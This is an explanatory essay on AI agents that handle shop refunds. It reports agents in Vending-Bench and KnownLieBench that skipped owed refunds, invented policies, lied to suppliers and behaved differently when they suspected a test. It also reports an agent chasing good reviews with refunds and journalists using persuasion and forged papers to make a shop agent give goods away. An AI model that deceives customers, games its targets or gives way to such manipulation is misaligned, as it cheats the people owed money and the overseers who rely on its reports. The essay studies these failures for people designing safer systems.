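Some agents keep notes from one conversation to the next, and a note can undermine a correct policy. Suppose that during the courier strike, a supervisor lets the shop's agent refund a kettle on day 40. The agent notes that it approved a late refund and that the customer was delighted, but it doesn't mention the strike. When another customer asks for a refund on day 40 in the spring, the agent searches its notes and finds this one, which makes a single exception look like a rule.

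*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents generalise from their notes in this way. In its main example, an agent records that caffeine relieved a user's headache, collects similar notes, and ends up recommending dangerous amounts of coffee. The test covers seven fields, including customer service, and gives each agent a mix of correct and misleading notes. The agent answers three related questions, and each answer becomes a new note. In some runs a simulated user also praises risky shortcuts and complains about careful answers.

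Without this feedback, GPT-4o gave an unsafe answer to 88.9% of the first questions and 91.7% of the third. With the feedback, the rate rose from 87.0% to 94.0%. In a separate set of tasks with tools, the feedback raised DeepSeek-V3.2's rate from 73.5% to 94.0%.

The high initial rates don't show what to expect in everyday use, because the researchers wrote the notes to mislead and used models that are now old. The increase from one question to the next is more informative, but it didn't always occur. Qwen3-235B stayed at about 77% without feedback and rose to 83.1% with it.

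Safety instructions lowered GPT-4o's rate on the first question only partly, from 88.9% to 72.2%. When the researchers also gave it a tool for correcting its notes, the rate fell to 58.9%. The same two measures lowered Qwen3-235B's rate from 76.9% to 49.1% and then to 20.4%. A business that lets its agent keep notes should therefore probably record the reason for every exception and let staff delete notes that have become misleading.

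An agent can also fail to look up a rule it has stored. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) describes Luna, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that runs a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, gave Luna $100,000 and a company card and told it to make a profit. Luna hired staff and wrote an attendance policy, then lost track of the policy. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but took no contractual action.

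Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended firing the worker, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. "We saw that a human boss would probably fire them much sooner," said Lukas Petersson, a co-founder.

This is a single case, and the lab's question came close to suggesting the answer, but the case does show that storing a policy is not enough. The model can apply only what is in its input, so either software has to insert the policy when it is relevant or the agent has to search for it. Luna didn't search until somebody prompted it. A shop could face the same problem in reverse if its agent failed to retrieve an exception that favoured the customer.

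### Who answers for what the agent tells customers

Air Canada learned in 2024 that a chatbot's wrong answer can cost a company money even if the chatbot can't make payments. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, and the airline later refused the refund.

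The case, Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot, and that customers don't have to check one part of the site against another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

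The tribunal's decisions do not bind courts. Air Canada said it would comply, so no higher court tested the reasoning, and it is unclear how far later rulings have followed it. The tribunal relied on the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation, which makes a business liable for careless false statements that a customer reasonably relies on, so a court in another common-law country could reach the same result without citing the case.

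A company takes on another risk when its agent can also pay refunds. If the shop's agent wrongly tells a customer that a 45-day-old purchase is still within the return window and pays the refund, the customer has both the money and a written statement that the refund was due, like the chat screenshot Moffatt used as evidence. The shop would probably struggle to recover the money.

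## How customers obtain refunds they are not owed

A customer can get an undeserved refund by persuading the agent to break the policy or by giving it false facts. A persuaded agent approves a refund even though the shop's own records show it is wrong, for instance because the customer bought the kettle 45 days ago, past the return deadline. If the customer instead sends a fake photo of a cracked kettle, the agent applies the policy correctly to damage that never happened. A rule check in code can block the late refund by checking the purchase date, but it can't catch the fake photo because the order database doesn't record whether the kettle is cracked.

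Human clerks fall for both tricks too, but a customer who fails with an agent can try a different story a minute later without embarrassment.

### Why a helpful model gives way

Developers train language models partly by rewarding replies that people rate highly. People tend to like being agreed with, so the models learn to agree with users even when they are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi et al., 2026) measured this by asking seven models exam questions and having a simulated user insist on a different answer. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model from Meta, gave up a correct answer in at least 96% of these conversations. Two versions of OpenAI's much newer GPT-6 Luna did so in at most 25%.

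Refusing a refund goes against this habit, and each time the customer insists, the model has another chance to fall back into it. After a long argument, the customer's messages may also take up far more of the model's input than the policy does. Still, repeating a demand seems less effective than one might expect. The models that gave in to Basta and colleagues' simulated users were most likely to do so at the first challenge, and stronger wording added little. Customers probably have a better chance if they keep changing the argument.

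False claims of authority work because they are easy to make and the model can't see who is typing. A clerk who doubts that a caller is the finance director can ring the finance department, but an agent has only the text it receives, unless the surrounding software checks the person's login and passes on the result.

Sympathetic stories are harder to deal with, because many of them are true and the company may want its agent to make exceptions. They matter most where the policy leaves room for judgment. In a pilot with one model, *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test with simulated customers, found that a customer's behaviour changed the outcome only where the policy allowed more than one. In *DRIP-R* (2026), which covers ambiguous retail policies, agents set up to be "very helpful" denied the fewest requests and agents set up to be "direct" denied the most. A company can therefore make its agent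 easier to persuade just by giving it a friendly tone, and rating the agent by customer reviews pushes it in the same direction.

### How one success spreads

All of an agent's customers deal with the same model and instructions, so a story that has worked once will probably work again for somebody else. If a story succeeds in 30% of attempts, and everyone who gets a refund shares it with five people who try it the next day, each success leads to 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 more, and the daily number of refunds grows by half every day. Starting from one refund, and at $50 each, the shop has paid 582 refunds after 14 days, or about $29,000. After 21 days the total would be nearly 10,000 refunds, or about $499,000, although somebody would surely have noticed by then, since more than 3,000 of those refunds fall on the last day.

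If the shop halves the success rate to 15%, each success leads to only 0.75 more on average, and the trick dies out after about four refunds, which cost $200. Halving the rate of ordinary errors only halves the loss, but halving the success rate of a trick that customers share can end the loss almost entirely. Real sharing is less regular than this, and one popular post could reach thousands of people on the first day.

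### Project Vend

The best-documented case of customers persuading a business agent is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Anthropic and Andon Labs, the startup behind Luna, set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set the prices and talked over Slack to the customers, who were Anthropic employees. Under its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, Claudius had to generate profits and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

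The shop lost money. Employees talked the agent into handing out discount codes, and other employees used those codes to bargain down prices it had quoted. The agent also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. According to Anthropic, the steepest loss came when the agent bought many metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid, because it had quoted prices without looking up the cost.

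The agent also made poor business decisions when nobody was trying to trick it. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold cola for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same cola was free, and didn't change the price when a customer pointed this out.

An employee asked why the agent offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. The agent praised the question and said it would drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It had agreed with the employee as readily as it agreed with customers, so the objection had no lasting effect.

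Employees also asked for harmful items and instructions, and the agent refused, but it mainly refused the kind of request that developers train models to refuse. Anthropic speculated that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant discounts. This is plausible, but Anthropic didn't test it, for example by having a model with different training run the shop.

### The AI manager

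For the second phase, Anthropic moved the agent to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave the agent a customer database, a web browser, a stock list showing what the agent had paid for each item, and a way to collect payment before placing an order. It added no special defences against manipulation.

It added a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets. Financial decisions needed the manager's approval. Discounts then fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager approved roughly 89% of requests to treat a customer leniently, refusing more than 100 and approving about eight times as many.

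A shop loses the whole price on a refund but only part of it on a discount. Suppose the kettle shop grants 100 discounts of $8 and 10 undeserved refunds of $40 in a week, which cost it $1,200 in total. If discounts then fall by 80% and refunds triple, discounts cost $160 and refunds cost $1,200. The total rises to $1,360, though a manager who looked only at discounts would think the problem was nearly solved.

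Even the fall in discounts was only partly the manager's doing, because Anthropic had meanwhile improved the agents' instructions and the employees were growing tired of haggling. The shop started to make money, but Anthropic concluded that this may have happened in spite of the manager.

Fixed procedures helped more. When someone asked for a new product, the agent now had to look up the price and delivery time before answering. It quoted higher prices and later delivery dates, but both were more realistic, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The stock list probably helped for a similar reason, since it showed the model an item's cost when it set the price.

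These measures did little against people who tried to fool the agent. During a vote on the manager's name, one employee claimed that an entire part of the company had voted the same way. The agent believed this without evidence. It then mistook the vote for one on who should be manager and announced that a member of staff was now the chief executive. The people running the experiment had to reinstate the AI manager.

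### The newsroom test

Anthropic's employees had been playing with the shop for months, so in November 2025 the company lent a version to The Wall Street Journal's newsroom. To Vima carries an account by the newspaper's columnist Joanna Stern. The first version of the agent there still ran on Sonnet 3.7. It followed its rules while only a handful of people were talking to it, but stopped following them after nearly 70 journalists joined the chat.

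One reporter sent the agent more than 140 messages over several hours to convince it that it was a different machine with different principles, and the agent made everything free for a day. Another reporter accused it of breaking a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods. The agent cut all its prices to zero. Around the same time, it approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

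The price cuts also show that one person's success can benefit other customers without anyone sharing the method. After one person persuaded the agent, every customer got free snacks. A refund agent that keeps notes between conversations could make the same mistake if a customer convinced it that the refund rule had changed.

The second version, which used Sonnet 4.5 and had the AI manager, ended the free offers and for a while refused requests for lower prices. Then the reporter who had sent the 140 messages produced forged company papers in which a board suspended the manager's authority and all sales for profit. The agent passed this on to the manager, which resisted at first but accepted the papers after discussing them with the agent, and everything was free again.

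Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the model lost track of its goals and rules more easily because the long history of messages had filled its input. Anthropic also said the model had fewer safeguards than the Claude its customers use. Unlike most customers seeking refunds, the journalists had three weeks, an invitation to cause trouble and nothing to lose. The test is good evidence that people could talk a 2025 agent and its AI manager out of their instructions, but it doesn't show how often ordinary customers would succeed.

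### Approvers that share the agent's blind spots

A company could reasonably ask a second agent to approve the first one's refunds. How much this helps depends on how the approver does on the particular cases that the first agent gets wrong:

wrong refunds paid = ineligible requests × agent's error rate × approver's miss rate on those errors

Suppose the shop's agent wrongly approves 5% of the 2,000 ineligible requests it receives each day, or 100. An approver that catches 90% of them lets through 10, which costs the shop $500 a day. An approver that runs on the same model as the agent may well accept the same stories. It might catch 90% of a random set of wrong refunds but only 20% of these 100, so the shop would pay 80 of them, or $4,000 a day.

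Anthropic found that its manager agent had many of the shop agent's deficiencies and blind spots, and attributed this to both running on the same model. In one case, an engineer proposed that the shop agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. The shop agent saw no problem, and the manager called the idea brilliant. They dropped it only after another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

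The two agents also relied on the same evidence. In the newsroom, the manager heard about the board's decision from the agent, and apparently neither had a reliable list of board members. A manager running another developer's model might also have believed the forged papers. Anthropic didn't test one, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the shared model from that of the shared information. It would be sensible for the kettle shop to use an approver that runs on a different model and reads the order record before the customer's story.

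Using one model for several agents can work. Anthropic also gave the shop a third agent, which designed and ordered T-shirts and other merchandise, and many of its products made a decent profit. Anthropic credits this partly to the clear division of work. The merchandise agent had its own job, whereas the manager had to notice errors that the same model had just made.

### Do newer models resist better?

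Basta and colleagues also tested their seven models as support agents that could change a customer's email address only if a system note confirmed the customer's identity. The simulated customers claimed authority, said others agreed with them, cited sources or repeated the demand. Five models, including both versions of GPT-6 Luna, never broke the rule in 960 conversations each with customers who lacked valid verification. They still made the change for at least 98% of the customers who passed the check. Ministral 3B, a very small model, broke the rule in 58 of 672 conversations, and 45 of those 58 violations followed a claim of authority.

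Llama was among the five models that never broke the rule, even though it had abandoned nearly all its correct exam answers. The system note probably explains the difference, because it showed the model whether the change was allowed and came from a source the customer couldn't influence. A shop can supply such a note for a purchase date, but not for a claim that the kettle arrived cracked or that a colleague promised a refund on the phone.

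*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents against much more capable simulated customers, who pursue a prohibited action in an online shop, adapt to the agent's replies and persist after a refusal. Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 28% of these conversations, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 34% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36%. These failures include cases in which the agent refused the prohibited action but then didn't complete the legitimate alternative. When the simulated customers had the same aim but no prepared strategy, the three models failed in 12% to 22% of conversations.

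Every customer in that test tries to manipulate the agent, so the rates don't apply to a shop's customers in general. But they suggest that strong models were still vulnerable to persuasion in 2026, and that a scripted test like the one with the email addresses can make an agent look safer than it is.

### What firmness costs honest customers

Telling an agent to stand firm can make it reject valid corrections as well as false claims. Basta and colleagues instructed models answering the exam questions to change an answer only if a fresh check or a specific argument supported the change. When a user who was wrong claimed authority, Llama gave in 11% of the time, down from 97%. When the user claiming authority was right, Llama accepted the correction only 38% of the time, down from 99%. GPT-6 Luna also accepted both kinds of challenge less often and became no better at telling them apart.

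Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates these two effects. Let H be the share of justified requests that an agent grants, and F the share of unjustified ones. Its ability to tell them apart is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(95%) is about 1.64. An agent that grants everything and an agent that refuses everything are equally bad at this, although the second one would look excellent in a test that counted only successful manipulation.

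Suppose the shop's agent grants 95% of justified requests and 20% of unjustified ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.5. The shop tells it to be firmer, and it now grants only 5% of unjustified requests. If d′ stays the same, it grants only 80% of justified ones. Each day, the agent refuses 300 more of the 2,000 unjustified requests, which saves $15,000. It also wrongly refuses 1,200 more of the 8,000 justified requests, or four for each additional unjustified request it refuses.

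The shop has to raise d′ to escape this trade-off. The instruction did that only for Llama, which had been giving in to nearly everyone. Better information is more promising, because an agent that can see the purchase date, the courier's record and a log of what staff have promised the customer has less need to judge how sincere a message sounds.

### Fake photos of damage

Online shops began to accept photos as proof of damage to avoid expensive or pointless returns. Sending back a broken $10 vase costs more than the vase is worth, and a seller has no use for a burnt pizza. Dishonest customers have long copied pictures of damage from review sites or altered their own in Photoshop, but this took some effort. They can now create a fake picture by typing a short description into an image generator.

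Chinese sellers complained around the Double 11 shopping festival in November 2025 that buyers were using AI-faked photos to claim refunds. Lu reported in the South China Morning Post that some buyers had photographed fruit they received and asked an AI tool to make it look mouldy. Another buyer sent a picture of a rusty electric toothbrush. By May 2026 the problem had grown enough for the authorities to launch detection tools, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Images Used in E-Commerce Refund Fraud in China* (2026). This source is an entry in a database of AI incidents whose summaries are AI-generated.

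Sellers elsewhere also report receiving AI-generated photos from customers. Bogg, an American maker of durable plastic bags, has found them among its customer-service requests, according to Modern Retail (2026). In October 2026 a Dubai café accused a customer of using one to claim a refund for a food delivery (Husain, 2026, *Dubai café says customer used AI to fake a food delivery disaster*). The following month, the owner of a Los Angeles pizzeria caught a customer who had sent a fake picture of a burnt pizza and asked for a full refund (Song, 2026, *AI Refund Scam*).

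People who know a product well are better placed to spot fake claims. The toothbrush seller said that buyers came to him with problems that "go against common sense", and Bogg's staff know that customers rarely receive a defective bag. An agent that handles thousands of products won't have this knowledge unless the shop provides it, for instance as a list of each product's known faults. These stories are a biased sample, because they reached the press only after somebody had spotted or suspected the fake, whereas successful frauds look like ordinary refunds.

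Customers can fabricate other evidence besides photos. Practical Ecommerce lists shipping records, delivery screenshots, and chats in which the merchant seems to approve the refund. A fake chat combines false evidence with persuasion, but the shop can easily check it against its own chat records. Photos of a damaged product are harder to check because the shop has no record of how the product looked when the customer opened the box.

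Figures on the scale of the problem come mainly from companies that sell protection against it. *Retailers struggle to spot AI-doctored images in refund requests* (Gülen, 2025) cites a 15% rise in AI-doctored refund claims reported by Forter, a fraud-detection firm. Forter sees claims from many retailers, so it can measure the trend well, but it also profits if retailers worry about it. We also can't tell from the 15% figure how common such claims are, because it could mean an increase from 2% of photo claims to 2.3%, or from 0.1% to 0.115%. The share matters more than the rise to a shop deciding whether to buy a detector.

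### Why most flagged photos are real

Of the shop's 10,000 daily requests, 3,000 come with a photo of damage, and 3% of those photos are fake. The shop buys a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real photos.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake photos | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Real photos | 146 | 2,764 | 2,910 |
| All photos | 227 | 2,773 | 3,000 |

Only 81 of the 227 flagged photos are fake, so the detector's accusations are right about 36% of the time. This surprises people who have just read that it catches 90% of fakes. Real photos are so much more common that a small share of them outnumbers a large share of the fakes. In general, with a share r of fakes, a catch rate s and a false-alarm rate f,

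share of flags that are right = s·r / (s·r + f·(1 − r))

The result depends heavily on how common fakes are. It falls to 15% if 1% of photos are fake and rises to 67% if 10% are. A seller's demonstration on a set of photos that is half fake would give 95%, which is accurate for that set but would mislead the shop.

A lower false-alarm rate would help much more than a higher catch rate. If the detector caught every fake, still only 38% of its flags would be right. If it still caught 90% of fakes but wrongly flagged only 1% of real photos, 74% of its flags would be right. Both rates are likely to change, since image generators keep improving and many phones now alter genuine photos automatically.

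If the agent refuses every flagged claim, the shop's refunds fall by $11,350 a day. Only $4,050 of that is prevented fraud. The shop owes the other $7,300 to 146 honest customers. Over a year, it would wrongly accuse about 53,000 people of fraud and refuse to refund their damaged goods. Some will complain, dispute the card payment or shop elsewhere. Some groups of customers may also be flagged more often than others.

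### Asking for more proof

A flag is more useful as a reason to ask for further evidence than as a reason to refuse a claim. Suppose the shop checks the 227 flagged claims a second time, with the same error rates, and refuses only those that fail both checks. It still stops 73 of the 90 fakes, but turns away about seven honest customers a day instead of 146. About 91% of its refusals are then correct.

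Using two checks works only if they err independently. A second image detector trained on similar pictures would probably be wrong about many of the same photos, just as the AI manager was wrong about the same stories as the agent. The courier's record of a damaged parcel, or the customer's earlier claims, would be better because they don't depend on the photo. The rule that refunds go only to the original card does not prevent this fraud, since the fraudster bought the kettle with that card.

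Some companies want customers to take the photo live, inside an app, so they can't upload one made earlier. *When Recalls Go Rogue*, an article by the US law firm Foley & Lardner about false claims in recalls, describes businesses that recommend this. One of them, the product-registration company Bawte, argues that uploaded photos of receipts no longer reliably prove a purchase, though it sells an alternative. A live photo is harder to fabricate, but it can't show whether the courier or the customer broke the kettle. Requiring one also excludes people who have already thrown the pieces away, as the customer's sister did with the box.

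The shop could also ask for the goods back. If postage and handling cost $8 per parcel, requiring returns for all 3,000 photo claims would cost $24,000 a day and prevent at most $4,500 in fraud. Requiring them only for the 227 flagged claims would cost about $1,800 and could prevent up to $4,050. Honest customers whose claims were flagged would still get their refunds, but they would have to pack up a broken kettle and wait longer for the money.

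## Targets that distort refund decisions

An agent can also make wrong refund decisions because the company judges it by the wrong measure. The company wants its agent to pay every refund the company owes and no others, but it can't measure that without rechecking each case. Review scores, the time taken to close a case and profit are easier to measure, so companies use them as proxy targets, which are measurable stand-ins for what they want. A measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to push it up or down, a problem that is older than AI and that economists call Goodhart's law.

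Suppose customers who receive a refund give the shop 4.6 stars on average and customers who don't receive one give it 1.8, whether or not the shop owed them the money. Of the 10,000 daily requests, 8,000 are justified.

| Agent | Average review | Refunds paid per day | Wrong decisions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the policy | 4.04 | $400,000 | 0 |
| Approves everything | 4.60 | $500,000 | 2,000 |
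| Refuses everything | 1.80 | $0 | 8,000 |

An agent rated by customer reviews scores best if it approves every refund, although this costs the shop $100,000 a day in undeserved refunds, while an agent rated by the money the shop keeps scores best if it refuses them all. Nobody would keep an agent that refused everyone, but smaller shifts also improve the score, because each undeserved refund raises the average rating a little and each wrongful refusal saves $50.

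Measuring profit over a longer period doesn't necessarily help. Suppose 30% of wrongly refused customers never return, which costs the shop $60 of future profit each, and 10% get their $50 back by disputing the card payment, for which the bank charges the shop another $20. A wrongful refusal then costs the shop 0.3 × $60 + 0.1 × $70 = $25 on average, which is still $25 less than paying the refund. The shop should pay these refunds because it owes them, but a profit target doesn't account for that obligation.

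A target for closing cases quickly can push the agent toward either approving or refusing refunds. Approving a request usually ends the conversation, while a refusal gives the customer a reason to argue. But a case also counts as closed when the customer gives up, so an agent can meet the target with a refusal that sounds final, even if it is wrong.

### The agent that chased reviews

Customer reviews affect a language model only if the company uses them in some way. The company may instruct the agent to aim for good reviews, or show the reviews to an agent that keeps notes on what pleased customers. It may also use the reviews to train the model further, which makes the kinds of reply that earned good ones more likely. Even if the agent never sees a review, staff can introduce the same target by using reviews to choose its instructions. If they try ten versions and keep the one with the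 best reviews, they will probably pick a lenient one.

Suja Viswesan, IBM's vice president of software cybersecurity, described the best-known case to CNBC in March 2026. A customer talked a customer-service agent into a refund that the policy didn't allow, then left a good review. The agent began granting refunds freely, apparently to collect more good reviews.

Viswesan's published account omits the company's name, how much it lost, how long the refunds went on and how the agent learned from the review. The agent may have saved a note that the refund had worked well, or the company may have been training it on customer ratings. It's also possible that the agent didn't learn anything. If the review was public, other customers may have read that the agent was easy to persuade, and it may have given in to each of them. The company would fix the first problem by deleting the note and the second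 by changing the training. A rule check in code would limit the damage in all three cases.

Retellings have made the case harder to judge. DigitalToday leaves out the review, which reduces the story to an agent that ignored its policy, and other versions add details that Viswesan's account doesn't support. The case is also a single anecdote from a company that sells security software. The mechanism is still credible, because in the tests of agents with misleading notes, praise for risky shortcuts made several models take more of them.

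### Refusing refunds to make a profit

Wrongful refusals are much better documented, though the evidence comes from simulations. Andon Labs, which helped run Project Vend, also runs a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending machine for a year. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version. The agent starts with $500, finds wholesalers, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for its location. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time. The agent is told it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year. In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version, several agents run machines at the same location.

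Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, finished a year of running a vending machine business with $8,017, while Gemini 3 made $5,478 and GPT-5.2 made $3,591, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Opus 4.6 did this partly by promising refunds and not paying them. The business magazine Inc. quotes its reasoning about a customer it had offered $3.50. The model wrote that the customer might leave a bad review or escalate the complaint, but decided to skip the payment because "every dollar matters". At the end of the year, it listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies and estimated the savings at hundreds of dollars, according to the fan site Claude World.

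Opus 4.7 and another Claude model, Mythos Preview, behaved similarly. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no lies about refunds or other deception by the next model, Opus 4.8, which still took part in price-fixing, but less often than its predecessors.

Opus 4.8 also earned much less, though probably not mainly because it was honest. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, often left its machine mostly empty, and charged more for a Coke than its competitors even after sales had stopped. A bigger concern is that it seemed to behave better to avoid a penalty built into the simulation, whereas an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had given ethical reasons for declining to do something unethical.

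In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that the improvement had partly reversed. Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing quote and reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". But it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. The company speculates that Fable 5 avoided misconduct based on how easy it is to detect rather than how much harm it does. If that is right, wrongful refund refusals are a likely problem, since each one is small and looks like a routine decision.

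Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182 in the solo version. It paid customers a total of only $8.54 in refunds across six runs of the competitive version, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). In one run, it reasoned that ignoring the emails would save money and computing costs, with no clear penalty. The record and the unpaid refunds come from different versions of the test, though TechRepublic describes them as results of the same experiment.

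Ignoring customers probably contributed little to Opus 5's earnings. GPT-5.6 Sol won the competitive version despite paying $655 in refunds, or about $109 per run, which is about 1% of Opus 5's record balance. The research group Epoch AI reports that Andon Labs estimates a good human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in a year. The models therefore lose far more through poor business decisions than they save on refunds.

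Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reported that Opus 5.5 no longer took part in price-fixing but still refused refunds, and that Grok 4.7 refused most of them. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428, but it lied to suppliers and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance at that point, $15,515, and never lied. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's input at the time or the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up.

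### Lying to customers about their rights

Vending-Bench tests a whole business, so refunds are only a small part of it. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (August 2026) examines what an agent tells a customer whose refund would cost the company money. Its test, KnownLieBench, covers eight kinds of customer service, including shop refunds, airline refunds, rental deposits and health insurance claims. The rules come from laws and official retailer policies.

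The hardest part of such a test is distinguishing a lie from a mistake. In each case, the researchers therefore first showed the model the policy and the customer's record and asked neutrally whether the customer was entitled to the money. They counted lies only when the model had answered correctly. The same model then handled the conversation, with private instructions that favoured the company's preferred outcome but didn't mention lying. In separate runs, the instructions told the model to deny the customer's entitlement and give a false explanation.

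Another language model played the customer, and a third looked for false claims by the agent. The third model had to support each finding with an exact quotation, which software checked against the transcript. In 64 of the 112 cases, the customer was owed the money. The researchers ran each case with customers who trusted the agent a lot, moderately or very little. The table shows how often seven of the 18 models lied to customers who were owed something, averaged over the three levels of trust.

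| Model | With a business incentive | When told to lie |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 36.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 37.5% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.1% | 86.4% |

Across all 18 models, the average lying rate was about 24% with only the incentive and 69% with the instruction to lie. The differences between models are more useful to a company than the average. GPT-5.5 never lied in either setting, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of its conversations without being told to. The results for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also agree with Vending-Bench, where Andon Labs found no deception by Opus 4.8 and found that GPT-5.5 quoted real prices.

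Agents most often lied by inventing a rule, such as a policy against refunds on opened packages. False claims about policy appeared in at least 82% of the lies in every field except debt collection, where agents relied more on pressure.

The agents lied to trusting and distrustful customers at nearly the same rate, but their lies succeeded much more often with trusting ones. Among the 11 models that lied most, about 18% of lies to distrustful customers succeeded, compared with 58% of lies to trusting ones. Suppose the kettle shop's agent had a profit target and lied in about 38% of cases, as these models did. It would lie to 3,040 of the 8,000 customers a day with justified requests. If they were all trusting, about 1,760 would leave without their refunds, and the shop would keep $88,000 a day that it owed them.

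A customer who believes an invented rule has no reason to complain, so wrongful refusals can also go unnoticed. The simulated customers were only a rough guide to how often this would happen, because the researchers decided in advance how readily each type would check the policy.

The researchers also trained a few open-weight models on the test. Rewarding honest answers significantly reduced lying, while rewarding outcomes that favoured the company did not significantly increase it. This is some evidence against the idea that any training for profit makes a model dishonest. The training was small-scale, though, and a company that trained an agent on millions of real conversations might get a different result.

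### How much depends on the instructions

*We let AI agents break the rules on Black Friday* (Dumey, 2026) describes a simulation in which World Wide Technology, a technology company, made agents' instructions harsher in stages and compared their behaviour. The simulated shop had too few bargains for its 12 shoppers. A store manager could throw people out, and a reseller operated in the car park. All 14 were agents, running on models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the models took turns in every role.

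Shoppers stole four times when the rules merely permitted stealing, nine times when the shoppers also had instructions to get the item no matter what, and 17 times when the company added that rules didn't matter. Even then, 81 of 96 shoppers never stole. One developer's models committed 29 of the 30 thefts, and two developers' models never stole.

Theft was much more common with one developer's models than the average suggests. Under the harshest instruction, each developer's models played 24 of the 96 shoppers. Fifteen shoppers stole something, and at most one of them was played by another developer's model. At least 14 of this developer's 24 shoppers therefore stole, compared with at most one of the other 72 given the same instruction.

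The company works with the developers and doesn't say whose models stole, so a shop can't use the result to choose a supplier. Dumey also warns that eight mornings per condition are too few to rank the developers. Still, one shopper promised 33 times not to take anybody's goods, then stole a television in the last minute. Asking an agent whether it will respect customers' rights is therefore a poor substitute for watching what it does when respecting them puts it at a disadvantage.

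### Would agents do this in a real shop?

All of these experiments except the IBM case are simulations, and Vending-Bench is an unusually harsh one. The agent has one goal and is told that nothing else counts. In the competitive runs with Opus 5, agents could report problems to management, but every message got the same automatic reply and nobody intervened. An agent that ignores the simulated customers may just have understood the task, much as a person who ignores imaginary customers to win a game isn't necessarily dishonest.

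Some models also detect that they are being tested. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th on Vending-Bench, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' results. The model recalled details of the benchmark's published description and treated customer complaints as test questions. A model that identifies a likely test may treat customers worse, on the reasoning that they don't exist, or better, on the reasoning that its conduct will be graded. Fable 5 gave the first reason for skipping a payment, and Opus 4.8 seemed to act on the second. The simulated rates could therefore be too high or too low.

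Project Vend, the one well-documented shop with real customers, had the opposite problem. The agent that Anthropic tested there gave goods away despite its profit target, perhaps because the older model's tendency to please people outweighed the target.

Still, the objection explains only part of the results. Under the same instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol paid refunds and GPT-6 Astra didn't lie, so a profit target doesn't force an agent to cheat. KnownLieBench found lying in short conversations about ordinary refunds, without a competition or a year-end score. A real company could easily reproduce the conditions of Vending-Bench by setting a profit target and having nobody read the complaints.

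In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents invent and run their own businesses with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives the first results. Three models each ran five businesses, with $1,000 per business and a rule that customers must be able to get refunds easily. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but ranked first by average profit because it spent little, losing an average of $89 per business. The test provides almost no evidence about refunds because there were so few sales, but it is an example of a profit target that rewards an agent for not doing its job.

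### Better targets

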